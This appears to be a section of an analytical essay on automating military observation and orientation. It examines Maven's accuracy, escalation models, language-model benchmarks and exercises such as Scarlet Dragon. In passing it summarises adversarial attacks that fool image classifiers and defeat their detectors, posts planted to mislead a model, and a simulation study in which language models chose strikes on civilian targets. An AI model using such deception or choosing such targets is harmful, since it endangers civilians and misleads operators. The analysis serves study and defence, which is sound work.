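White says that limited predict-act systems are already in use, and cites the Aegis and Phalanx ship defenses, the Iron Dome air defense system and Ukrainian drones that finish an attack by themselves when jammed. These systems predict where a missile or vehicle will be in the next few seconds, not what an enemy commander intends. For planning, the most automated example White gives is software that proposes courses of action with confidence levels. So armed forces will clearly automate an action when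 the prediction is mostly physics and a person would be too slow. White's examples don't show them automating actions based on predictions about people, the step that would make a preemptive attack automatic.

White's main safeguard is for commanders to set the threshold themselves, close to certainty in a tense crisis and lower in fast defensive fighting. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that acting on a correct prediction gains B, acting on a wrong one costs C, and the prediction has probability p of being right. Acting pays on average if

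pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

For a ship under missile attack, a successful interception might be worth 100 times what a wasted interceptor costs, so the threshold for firing is a 1/101 probability, or about 1 percent, that the threat is real. In a crisis, a mistaken attack might do 100 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, which raises the threshold to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

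The calculation works only if the confidence score matches the real probability. If the launcher detector's scores had come from the test full of launchers, they would have been 98 percent, and a commander with a threshold of 95 percent would have authorized action on every flagged vehicle, although only 18 percent were launchers. White most wants commanders to use this safeguard in crises between nuclear powers. These crises are so rare that developers have almost no cases for checking a score, so the safeguard is least reliable there.

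### Automated systems that react to each other

White compares the danger of escalation to the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading programs erased about a trillion dollars of US share value in minutes, by White's figure. In the military version, a sensor glitch or a planted false signal leads one country's software to make a confident but wrong prediction and act on it. The other country's software responds, and both sides may be fighting before their leaders know a crisis has started.

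Speed is distinct from escalation. Suppose each side responds to the other's last action with r times as much force. After n responses, the force is rⁿ times what it was at the start. If r is 1.5, ten responses multiply it by about 58. If r is 0.5, ten responses reduce it to about a thousandth. Faster machines don't change r, but they leave a person less time to notice what is happening and step in.

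On this model, White's most useful proposal is to make restraint the default under uncertainty, through defensive, non-lethal or standby actions, because that lowers r. Such a rule would still allow shooting down an incoming missile, but not a preemptive strike.

The comparison with markets is imperfect. A stock exchange can stop trading for everybody and cancel bad trades, but nobody can do that for two hostile states. But governments have much stronger reasons than traders to keep a person between the prediction and the action. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) questions the common assumption that AI will speed up combat and make accidental escalation more likely. A clever enemy will try to change any problem that software becomes good at solving, so wars may instead drag on without a clear result. Nobody has seen two heavily automated forces confront each other in a nuclear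 crisis, so both forecasts remain speculative.

White also recommends circuit breakers, filters that warn of deception, red teams that try to fool their own side's AI systems, and random audits in which staff officers reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind an AI-generated plan. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already suggested limiting AI's role in decisions and committing to restraint in offensive operations that use AI.

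The audits matter most for orientation, because they would keep officers in practice at making sense of reports. In an audit, a staff can trace which reports a conclusion rests on if the software keeps good records, but nobody can work through a large neural network's calculations by hand. The audits also use up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. That is much easier to accept in training than in combat, where people already struggle to verify a system's recommendations independently, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

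### What experts do when they recognize a situation

White supports the idea of recognition with the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which describes how tactical and fire commanders recognize a familiar kind of situation and respond without comparing options. White concludes that fused displays have automated this step.

A reader's reply published under White's essay disagrees and calls the fused picture "algorithmically curated Observation". Recognition in Klein's sense, according to the reply, takes four linked abilities, and software that classifies patterns may capture only the first:

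- reading cues and forming expectations from them;
- noticing anomalies, including things that ought to be there and aren't;
- imagining an action far enough ahead to see where it would fail;
- building a causal story that makes sense of the situation.

In the example of the column at night, reading the cues gives "twelve trucks in convoy, heading for the bridge". An officer who looks for anomalies asks why reserves would carry bedding. If the officer then imagines carrying out an order to fire on the column at the bridge, the obvious risk is that the trucks are full of civilians. The story that people are leaving the town explains the bedding, the uneven spacing and the direction of travel.

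The reply is right that a cleaner map doesn't do any of this for the officer. It may even make the work harder, because an officer looking at twelve identical truck symbols can no longer see the bedding, and perhaps not the spacing either.

But the reply goes too far in treating the fused picture as observation only. Software that infers that an air-defense battery is present and suggests where its missing launchers should be has formed an expectation, and it can report when something expected is absent. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that flags a group of armored vehicles because they are too spread out for a defense and too irregular for an attack. Software can also simulate physical actions to predict, for example, whether a convoy will reach a bridge before the engineers do.

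The reply also weakens its own argument here. It describes a confidence score as "calcified history", the product of training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years before the war. If that is right, the software already contains a kind of orientation that other people built into it in peacetime. The important question is then whether a human or machine can drop those assumptions when they turn out to be wrong, which is the part of orientation Boyd cared about most.

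The reply's remedy is for a staff to pause briefly before acting on machine output. Officers would use the pause to ask whether a label is a fact or a probability and which single indicator would most change their assessment. This seems easy and sensible for one convoy. But a staff can't pause over each of thousands of detections, so the reply proposes that the pauses depend on the level of command and the stakes.

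### Novelty and scarce data

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) makes the fullest academic case that orienting requires people. Johnson starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's observation that war is directed at an opponent who reacts. War is therefore non-linear, meaning that small causes can have large effects and the whole may differ from the sum of its parts. Machine-learning systems generalize from past data, but for many important situations that data is sparse, biased or deliberately falsified. For a nuclear crisis, developers would have to rely on simulations.

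Johnson argues that people can cope with new situations by abduction (inferring the best available explanation for surprising facts) and by reflecting on their own thinking. He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement commanders in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them.

Non-linearity is a weaker premise than it looks, because it limits people as much as machines. If an error in measuring the current situation doubles every hour, it grows from its starting size δ to an unacceptable size Δ in log₂(Δ/δ) hours, so measuring ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 hours of useful forecasting. This is true for any forecaster, human or machine. Weather is chaotic too, and forecasters still predict it usefully several days ahead. Johnson admits that human decisions in such conditions are far from perfect and claims only that experience, culture and emotion give people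 "a sporting chance". He doesn't compare people and machines in the same unfamiliar situation.

Later progress in AI has weakened the premise that machines cannot reason by abduction more than any other. Johnson was writing about "narrow" systems, which perform one kind of task, and took his examples from image recognition, the computer game StarCraft II and simulated dogfights. He called such algorithms static, pre-defined and isolated. Current language models can suggest several explanations for odd facts, say what evidence would distinguish them and revise their answer when a new report arrives. If told about the bedding, the spacing and the direction of travel, they can easily suggest that families are leaving a town. Pfaff considers support for abduction one of the most valuable things AI offers a staff. Johnson conceded that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human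 intelligence, could complete the whole loop without people.

Some of Johnson's other premises hold up better. Nuclear crises have been rare, so even more capable models have few records of them to learn from, although generals have no experience of nuclear war either. Deception may become a bigger problem, because an enemy has more reason to study a model that is better and more widely used. If many headquarters rely on the same model, a deception that works on one may work on all of them.

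Better predictions also don't determine what a country should risk its soldiers' lives for, or when it should make peace. These choices belong mainly to the decide stage, but they affect orientation too, because a staff has to know what it is trying to protect before it can rank threats.

Johnson's most durable point is that the boundary between the machine's predictions and the commander's judgment will probably blur, partly because people under stress tend to defer to machines and partly because software that filters information controls what reaches them. As models improve, people have more reason to defer to them, which makes the boundary harder to maintain. For the same reason, he doubts that armed forces could confine AI's effects to minor tactical decisions.

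He also expects who does the orienting to change. Senior commanders with a live view of the battlefield may start directing small units from afar, as "tactical generals", while junior officers get less practice at reading a situation themselves. If communications fail, those officers will have to judge the situation without help from AI or a senior commander. The shift to remote direction would also erode the shared experience that Boyd wanted command to be based on.

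### Predicting physics and predicting people

A more precise boundary comes from Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from the same Georgetown center. They ask commanders to consider three things about a decision-support system:

- **Scope** is whether the commander is using the system for a job and a setting that suit it. Performance can collapse when conditions differ from those in the training data.
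- **Data** is whether the training data supports the system's conclusions. Sensors cover some areas better than others, enemies deceive them, and there have been few wars to learn from.
- **Human-machine interaction** is how well the person and the system perform together, given that language models can state false information confidently and that people have biases of their own.

In discussing scope, Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Armed forces have long used physics-based models to predict things such as how a munition's fragments will spread. Models of whole campaigns also need assumptions about how people fight, and researchers have found that few of the tactical and operational models outside physics were ever adequately validated. Planners still find them useful for organizing decisions and challenging assumptions.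 But Probasco and colleagues say that no amount of data can remove all the uncertainty from a question such as "What will the enemy do?"

A small game shows why. An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one of them. The attacker gains 3 by striking the north unguarded, 1 by striking the south unguarded, and nothing by striking a guarded place. If the attacker strikes north with probability q, the defender expects to lose 3q by guarding the south and 1 − q by guarding the north. The attacker does best by making these losses equal, which gives q = 1/4.

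Software that has analyzed this attacker's behavior will predict "south" and be right 75 percent of the time. But the prediction doesn't reduce the defender's average loss, which is 0.75 whichever side it guards. If the defender always guards the south, the attacker can switch to the north and gain 3.

Software can often narrow down what an enemy might do because enemies have habits, need roads and fuel, and sometimes send orders that the other side can intercept. A single forecast can involve both movement and intent. For example, distance and speed mostly determine whether a column reaches a bridge by 03:00, but whether it is going there to fight depends on what the people in it want.

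Even a correct forecast can mislead someone who misinterprets it. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and learned that he would destroy a great empire. Croesus assumed this meant Persia and attacked, but the empire he destroyed was his own.

### When a machine's conclusion deserves trust

Pfaff draws a similar line, based on what a staff can check. If a model labels an object as a tank, an operator can look at the image. Developers can also count the model's errors and test it in varied conditions, which gives the staff a record on which to base its trust. But nobody can check a forecast of enemy intent beforehand, and people may disagree about it even afterward, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff cites a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies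 from wolves but was actually responding to snow in the background.

Borrowing terms from John Kay and Mervyn King, Pfaff calls problems with a right answer that more data can help to find "puzzles", and problems of intent and deception "mysteries". For mysteries, he proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits its environment. He divides this into three parts:

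- Representational fit covers whether the system shows relevant facts accurately, at the right level of detail and with their uncertainty visible.
- Inferential fit covers whether its explanations account for the evidence, agree with other knowledge and help a commander choose what to do.
- Adaptive fit covers whether decisions turn out well and whether the system improves when it receives feedback.

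The framework improves on fusion latency because it covers more than speed. But Pfaff is too pessimistic about testing forecasts. If a forecast gives an attack a 70 percent chance and no attack comes, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the results of many such forecasts can show that the 70 percent figure is wrong. If the forecasts are accurate, about 280 out of 400 should come true, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 18. Getting enough cases is difficult, and with only 20 forecasts, any count from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. Acting on a forecast also interferes with the test, since an enemy who sees new guards at a bridge may call off the attack.

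The framework could also do harm by asking designers to aim for "cognitive resonance", which the researchers who proposed it define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an officer expects enemy reserves and the system reports them, the resonance is 1, and the families on the road are in more danger than before. Pfaff knows that relying on experience can reinforce people's biases, and he wants officers to question outputs. But a measure of agreement would still give high scores to systems that confirm their users' mistakes, unless testers also counted how often the system corrected its user.

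### What would settle the argument

A fair test would give the same unfamiliar scenarios to experienced staffs, to software alone and to staffs using the software. Only the organizers would know what was really happening in each scenario. A live opponent would try to deceive every group, and halfway through, the organizers would introduce a report that contradicts the obvious interpretation. They would measure how long each group took to abandon a wrong interpretation. They would also count how often each group abandoned a right one, because a group that changed its mind at every stray report would otherwise look good at reorienting.

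| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation shortens both stages and frees commanders to think (Matei and Reed) | Staffs with the software interpret events faster and at least as accurately | They act sooner but misread the enemy's purpose more often |
| The loop is turning into predict-act (White) | Armed forces let software act on forecasts of what people will do | Automatic action stays limited to missiles and other physical trajectories |
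| A fused picture is only better-selected observation (the reply to White) | Staffs with only the fused picture miss anomalies that staffs with the raw reports notice | The software points out the anomalies and finds the right explanation first |
| Novel situations require human orientation (Johnson) | Software falls further behind experienced staffs as scenarios become less familiar | Software does as well as they do, or better, against a live opponent |
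| Fit is a good basis for trust (Pfaff) | Systems that score well on fit later produce better forecasts and decisions | Scores rise when users agree with the system, whether or not it is right |

The claim about escalation needs a separate experiment with automated systems on both sides. Researchers would vary the speed and strength of the systems' responses independently. If fast but restrained systems de-escalate without intervention, White's restrained defaults would deserve more attention than attempts to slow the machines.

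## Tests of recognition software and language models

Public tests have measured how often recognition software labels an object correctly, how often a language model guesses when it should decline to answer, and how easily an opponent can fool either one. Because the machine works alone in these tests, they show what output a staff would receive but not how the staff would use it.

### The 60 percent figure for Maven

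According to the best-known figure, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares this with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere. The article credits the figures to Bloomberg, which published them in February 2024. Manson, who covered Maven for Bloomberg, saw a demonstration at the corps in about 2023, according to an interview that Hendrix published as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The figures are therefore old and are weak evidence of how well Maven works today.

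Neither figure comes with a definition of "correctly". A score of 60 percent could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images, that 60 of every 100 objects it labeled "tank" were tanks, or, in video, that it was right in 60 percent of frames.

Early Maven software examined each frame separately. Manson told Hendrix that in Somalia, where the project first tried its algorithms, the markings flickered so distractingly that analysts soon stopped using them. Suppose software finds a truck in 60 percent of frames. If its misses were independent, it would miss the truck in five consecutive frames only 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, of the time, so the software would mark almost every truck within a fraction of a second. But a branch that hides a truck in one frame usually hides it in the next, so the share of trucks found can't be calculated from the share of frames alone.

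The gap between 60 and 84 percent also doesn't settle whether analysts should use the software. Suppose both figures are shares of tanks found:

- If the analyst and the software search separately and their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.16 × 0.40, or 6.4 percent, and together find about 94 percent.
- If the software misses every tank that the analyst misses, they find 84 percent together, and the software has added nothing except speed.
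- If the analyst looks only at objects the software has flagged, they can't find more than 60 percent, which is worse than the analyst working alone.

There is some evidence that people and software miss different things. During an American raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, as Kraus recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. These are single, memorable cases, and they don't show how often the software misses people whom analysts notice.

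### Misses and false alarms

Recognition software can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If 1 percent of the vehicles in a region are tanks, a program that labels every vehicle "not a tank" is right 99 percent of the time but finds no tanks.

The opposite problem appeared in Ukraine. Long after the US military began using Maven there, the software still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometer it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, it would make 4,000 false detections in an area 20 kilometers on each side. If the area contained 100 tanks and the software found 60 of them, only 1.5 percent of the 4,060 objects it flagged would be tanks. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each object would need more than 11 hours to check them all. Reporting only that the software found 60 percent of the tanks would be accurate but would leave out the false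 detections.

Kraus also writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The difference between this and the 98.5 percent error rate may come from how rare the targets were, as in the launcher example, and not from the quality of the software.

The right confidence threshold depends on the task. A staff watching for an attack may accept many false alarms to avoid missing an enemy column, while a staff compiling a list of proposed targets should worry more about false detections. A commander judging a detector needs to know how often it misses real targets and how often it raises false alarms at the threshold the staff will use.

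The software can also label an object correctly but give the wrong location. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a third discussion of Manson's book, reports that Maven's output in Ukraine was off by as much as 50 meters. On a city street, that can be the distance between a military vehicle and a home.

Nearly all of these figures come from Manson's reporting, so three reviews of the same book should not count as independent confirmations. The general picture is credible because the details are specific and, according to Kraus, Manson conducted hundreds of interviews. But the test conditions behind the percentages are not public.

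### Why accuracy falls in unfamiliar scenes

A recognition model learns whatever features separate the labeled objects from everything else in its training images, whether those features belong to the object or to the place. If most of the images show people against pale ground, the model may identify a person by a dark upright shape, a cue that is much less useful in front of dense trees. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

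A model's average score depends on where testers took their images. If a model succeeds on 70 percent of desert images and 30 percent of jungle images, it will score 66 percent on a test set that is nine-tenths desert and one-tenth jungle. In a country that is nine-tenths jungle and one-tenth desert, the same model will succeed 34 percent of the time. A commander who knew only the 66 percent figure would have no warning of the drop.

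Recognition software can also fail when an object's appearance changes. Maven's algorithms had trouble recognizing Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Snow also caused problems because it covers the ground and part of the vehicle. In earlier trials, the algorithms had labeled clouds as flying school buses, trees as people and rocks as buildings. Such mistakes can come with high confidence scores because a typical classifier divides its confidence among the labels it has. If it has no label for a wrecked tank, a high score for "truck" may mean only that the other labels fit even worse.

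Developers can fix much of this by retraining. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes how American teams responded when the software did badly in Ukraine in early 2022. They collected more satellite images, asked companies such as Microsoft to retrain their models overnight, and used the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. The models then began to find vehicles.

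Retraining requires images of the new conditions, which people have to label. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The Maven team tested or built more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for Ukraine. A force's recognition software may therefore be least reliable in the first days of a war in an unfamiliar place, when the force also knows least about the enemy.

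NGA has tried to shorten this period. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a system that trains a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Faster training helps, but a unit still has to set aside some of its new images to test the model. If the unit trains and tests the model on the same few tanks in the same field, it will learn little about how the model handles tanks elsewhere.

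Recognition on small drones has proved harder still. Maven's developers collected a huge set of images of Chinese ships, and in demonstrations their algorithms sometimes recognized a destroyer. But Manson told Hendrix that spray on a small boat's lens could make the software lose a ship it was following, and that the team had difficulty installing the algorithms on different manufacturers' drones. The demonstrations don't show how often the software would recognize a destroyer in bad weather.

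### What newer tests have measured

Official statements since 2025 mostly concern speed. In the same speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, and reported that their delays had improved by 80 percent in a year. Speed doesn't show whether the conclusions are correct. NGA had also begun accrediting models for reliability, and Whitworth announced that two had passed, including one that Maven uses. Accreditation is a useful step, but it doesn't by itself give a commander an error rate.

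CSIS writes that by all accounts the Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but it cites evidence about productivity and gives no accuracy rate. No figure newer than the 60 percent appears to be public, so outsiders can reasonably expect the current software to be better but can't know by how much.

Tests of general-purpose AI models are more recent. Those below cover skills that a military staff would need, though none is a military test. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) asked twelve models about changes on the ground over four decades of satellite images, repeating each question three times in total. The table shows how four of the models did on 226 questions with checkable answers.

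| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer would hardly improve the accuracy of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. When asked each of 226 questions three times, it gave the right answer 602 times out of 678 (89 percent), and its majority answer was right on 203 questions (90 percent). Most of its failures were on questions it got wrong every time, which repetition can't fix. An analyst who treats three matching answers from one model as three pieces of evidence would also be double-counting.

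The six leading models gave mixed results on 13.7 percent of mapping questions, compared with 4.6 percent of questions they could answer by calculating from recorded variables. Identifying what is in an image still seems less dependable than working with numbers already extracted from it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual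 perception than with text.

The researchers selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so these error rates do not represent ordinary work. However, a headquarters is still less likely to get many correct answers in a row than one. If each answer has an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a staff that asks about 20 images in a night has a 54 percent chance (0.97²⁰) of getting no wrong answers.

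### Conflicting reports, missing facts and intent

Orientation usually starts from reports that disagree. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models handle such conflicts by giving them pairs of Wikipedia passages with contradictory facts. All the models had trouble writing answers that reflected the conflict, especially when noticing it required some reasoning. Current models would probably do better, but the failure is worth testing for in any model because it is easy to overlook. If one patrol reports tanks behind the trucks and another reports none, someone who reads a summary that mentions only the first report cannot tell that the patrols disagreed.

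A model also needs to decline questions it can't answer correctly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in November 2025, at 53 percent, and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 41 of every 100 questions and declined to answer about 6.

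A year later, the rates varied widely between models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The fall from 88 percent to 11 or less among Google's models shows that frequent guessing is not a fixed property of language models. Replacing the model inside a platform like Maven could therefore change how often the staff receives a guess, even if the new model is just as knowledgeable.

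The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is easy to misread. Suppose one model knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest, while another knows 50 and guesses wrongly on 12 percent of the rest. Both give six wrong answers, but the first gives 96 answers, of which 6 percent are wrong, and the second gives 56, of which 11 percent are wrong. A staff would want to know both the rate of guessing and the percentage of the answers it receives that are wrong.

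AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall of facts. An intelligence officer would more often give the model a night's reports and ask a question whose answer isn't in them, such as why a column of twelve trucks left a town. A model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact about maritime law may still make up a reason for the trucks' departure. Testing for this would require sets of reports written to leave some questions unanswered.

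Intent is harder to test because the tester has to know what the enemy meant to do. Historical battles have known outcomes, but a model's training data may include accounts of them. In an invented scenario the tester can set the enemy's intent, but an invented enemy may behave more predictably than a real one. The wording of the question could also affect the result. Manson told Bateman that these models tend to agree with the person asking. If so, an officer who asks whether the vehicles are the enemy's reserves may get a different answer from one who asks who is in them. Testers could measure the effect by asking both questions about the same reports.

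### A test of decisions in simulated wars

The most relevant military benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), tests a later stage of the loop. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for countries in conflict and chose actions over many turns. Drinkall distinguishes systems that collect and display battlefield data, which help with observing and orienting, from systems that suggest courses of action, and places this study in the decision stage.

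Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and counted how often each one targeted civilian objects, which breaks the rule in the law of war that attackers must distinguish between civilian and military targets. Drinkall separately counted "dual-use" targets, which have both civilian and military functions, and gave strikes a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm each model would accept.

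All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

Drinkall set the crises in three regions to check for regional bias, meaning that a model treats the same kind of crisis differently depending on where it happens. This check would be valuable for orientation too, because if a model labels a convoy hostile in one country and ordinary traffic in another on otherwise identical evidence, its assessment rests on an assumption that the staff may not know about.

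The results can't show why a model chose a civilian target. It may have misidentified the object, which would be a failure of orientation, or identified it correctly and chosen it anyway. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model to classify each object before choosing an action. Drinkall also stresses that the models were off-the-shelf versions, that strategic decisions rarely have one right answer, and that the study doesn't predict how specially adapted military systems would behave. Newer models have since replaced all three. The large difference between the three is the finding most likely to last, since it means that the risk to civilians a force accepts depends on which supplier it chooses.

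### Decoys, camouflage and altered images

Weather, terrain and wording can make a scene difficult by accident, but an enemy can also do so on purpose, using camouflage to cause missed detections and decoys to cause false alarms. Armies did this long before AI. In the Kosovo war of 1999, for example, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks for NATO aircraft to find.

A third kind of deception targets only the software. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made a model turtle that still looked like a turtle to people, but an image classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and labeled it correctly in two. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) came closer to military conditions by altering the appearance of real cars and their surroundings. The changes significantly reduced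 a detector's ability to find the cars from above, although lighting, weather and distance made the effect harder to achieve.

Both studies used civilian software that the researchers could examine, whereas an enemy may not have a copy of the model it wants to fool. The studies still show that good performance on ordinary images does not guarantee good performance on images prepared to fool the model.

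A human check won't catch a good dummy tank, because it fools the analyst as well as the software. An altered car fools only the software, so anyone who looks at the original image will see a car. But if the software never flagged the car, the analyst has no particular reason to look at that image.

Recognition models are easier to deceive because they are predictable. A model normally produces the same output for the same input, so an opponent who obtains it, or one that behaves similarly, can test alterations in advance and use only those that work. Human analysts also have habits, but they differ from one another and may become suspicious after being fooled. An opponent who knows what produces the label "tank" can choose where tanks appear on the other side's map. It could make an attack seem likely in the north while its real force stays unlabeled in the south. In Boyd's terms, the opponent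 would be shaping the other side's orientation by altering what that side observes.

A deception does more damage when every headquarters uses the same model. Suppose a deception has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one model. If five headquarters use the same model and see the same scene, there is a 30 percent chance that all five are fooled. If they use five models whose weaknesses are unrelated, that chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. There is still an 83 percent chance that at least one model is fooled, but when the models disagree, the staffs have a reason to look again. Models trained on similar images tend to share weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

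Using different types of sensor offers similar protection. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 80 dummies that look identical to a camera, so an object that looks like a tank has a 20 percent chance of being one. A second sensor that measures something else, such as heat, might confirm 90 percent of the tanks and wrongly confirm 20 percent of the dummies. It would confirm 18 tanks and 16 dummies, raising the chance that a confirmed object is a tank to 53 percent. But nearly half the confirmed objects would still be dummies, and the sensor would have missed two tanks.

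An opponent can deceive two kinds of sensor at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied self-driving systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner. They designed objects that the combined system failed to detect in more than 90 percent of cases. A second sensor still makes deception harder, especially if the opponent doesn't know which sensor is in use.

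Anomaly checks look for signs that an image has been altered or differs from the training data. They can catch deceptions whose makers didn't expect a check. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such methods and defeated all of them with attacks that took the check into account. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, got past thirteen newer defenses of various kinds. The researchers knew how each defense worked, which a real enemy might not, but a force shouldn't count on keeping that secret for a whole war.

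The same problem affects language models, which may read text that an enemy wrote. Manson told Hendrix that in Ukraine, Maven took in social media posts, including videos of missile explosions, and that the Americans used the mood of posts to judge whether local people were losing the will to fight. Because anybody can post on social media, an enemy could use posts to make a town look ready to surrender, without having to defeat image recognition.

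Red teams, which White wants commanders to use against their own systems, are good at finding weaknesses that developers didn't think of. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial of software that detects people, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the sensor so that engineers could improve the software. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded by moving or covering themselves in ways that weren't in the training data. The engineers could add those tricks to the data, but they would then need new Marines with new ideas to find what the software still missed.

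## What military exercises show about speed and understanding

In an exercise, a staff uses the software under a deadline, so observers can measure how people and software perform together. The published results of American exercises since 2020 mostly cover speed, manpower and the number of options produced, and very few cover whether commanders understood the situation better.

### Twenty people and two thousand

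The best-known result comes from the US Army's XVIII (18th) Airborne Corps, which refined the Maven Smart System through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The 2003 cell has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

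The Scarlet Dragon exercises began with basic simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets. Soldiers found possible targets, identified and located them, removed any they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired. The comparison therefore covers the whole OODA loop and doesn't show how much of the saving came from observing and orienting. Some of it came from simpler improvements, since without Maven the Army's fire planners had no easy access to satellite images and staffs manually handled requests for permission to fire.

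Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Many of the interviewees had built or used the system and had reasons to think well of it. The comparison does not include a definition of "performance", the number of targets or an error rate.

The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 were the people in the cell, while the 2,000 were staff the 2003 cell "benefitted" from, who could include people supporting it from elsewhere. If another 180 people outside the corps's cell had supported its 20, the reduction in staff would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The 2003 cell was also fighting a real enemy and using the networks and satellites of its day.

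*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. But doing the same work at the same pace with a hundredth of the people saves labor rather than time.

Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Even a 2 percent error rate would mean 20 mistakes an hour.

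The exercises were useful for finding faults. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and the corps did not reach the result with 20 people until 2022. At one point soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

### The DASH experiments

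In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, companies and a team of military programmers build software for one type of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in combat, then try the software in a simulated battle.

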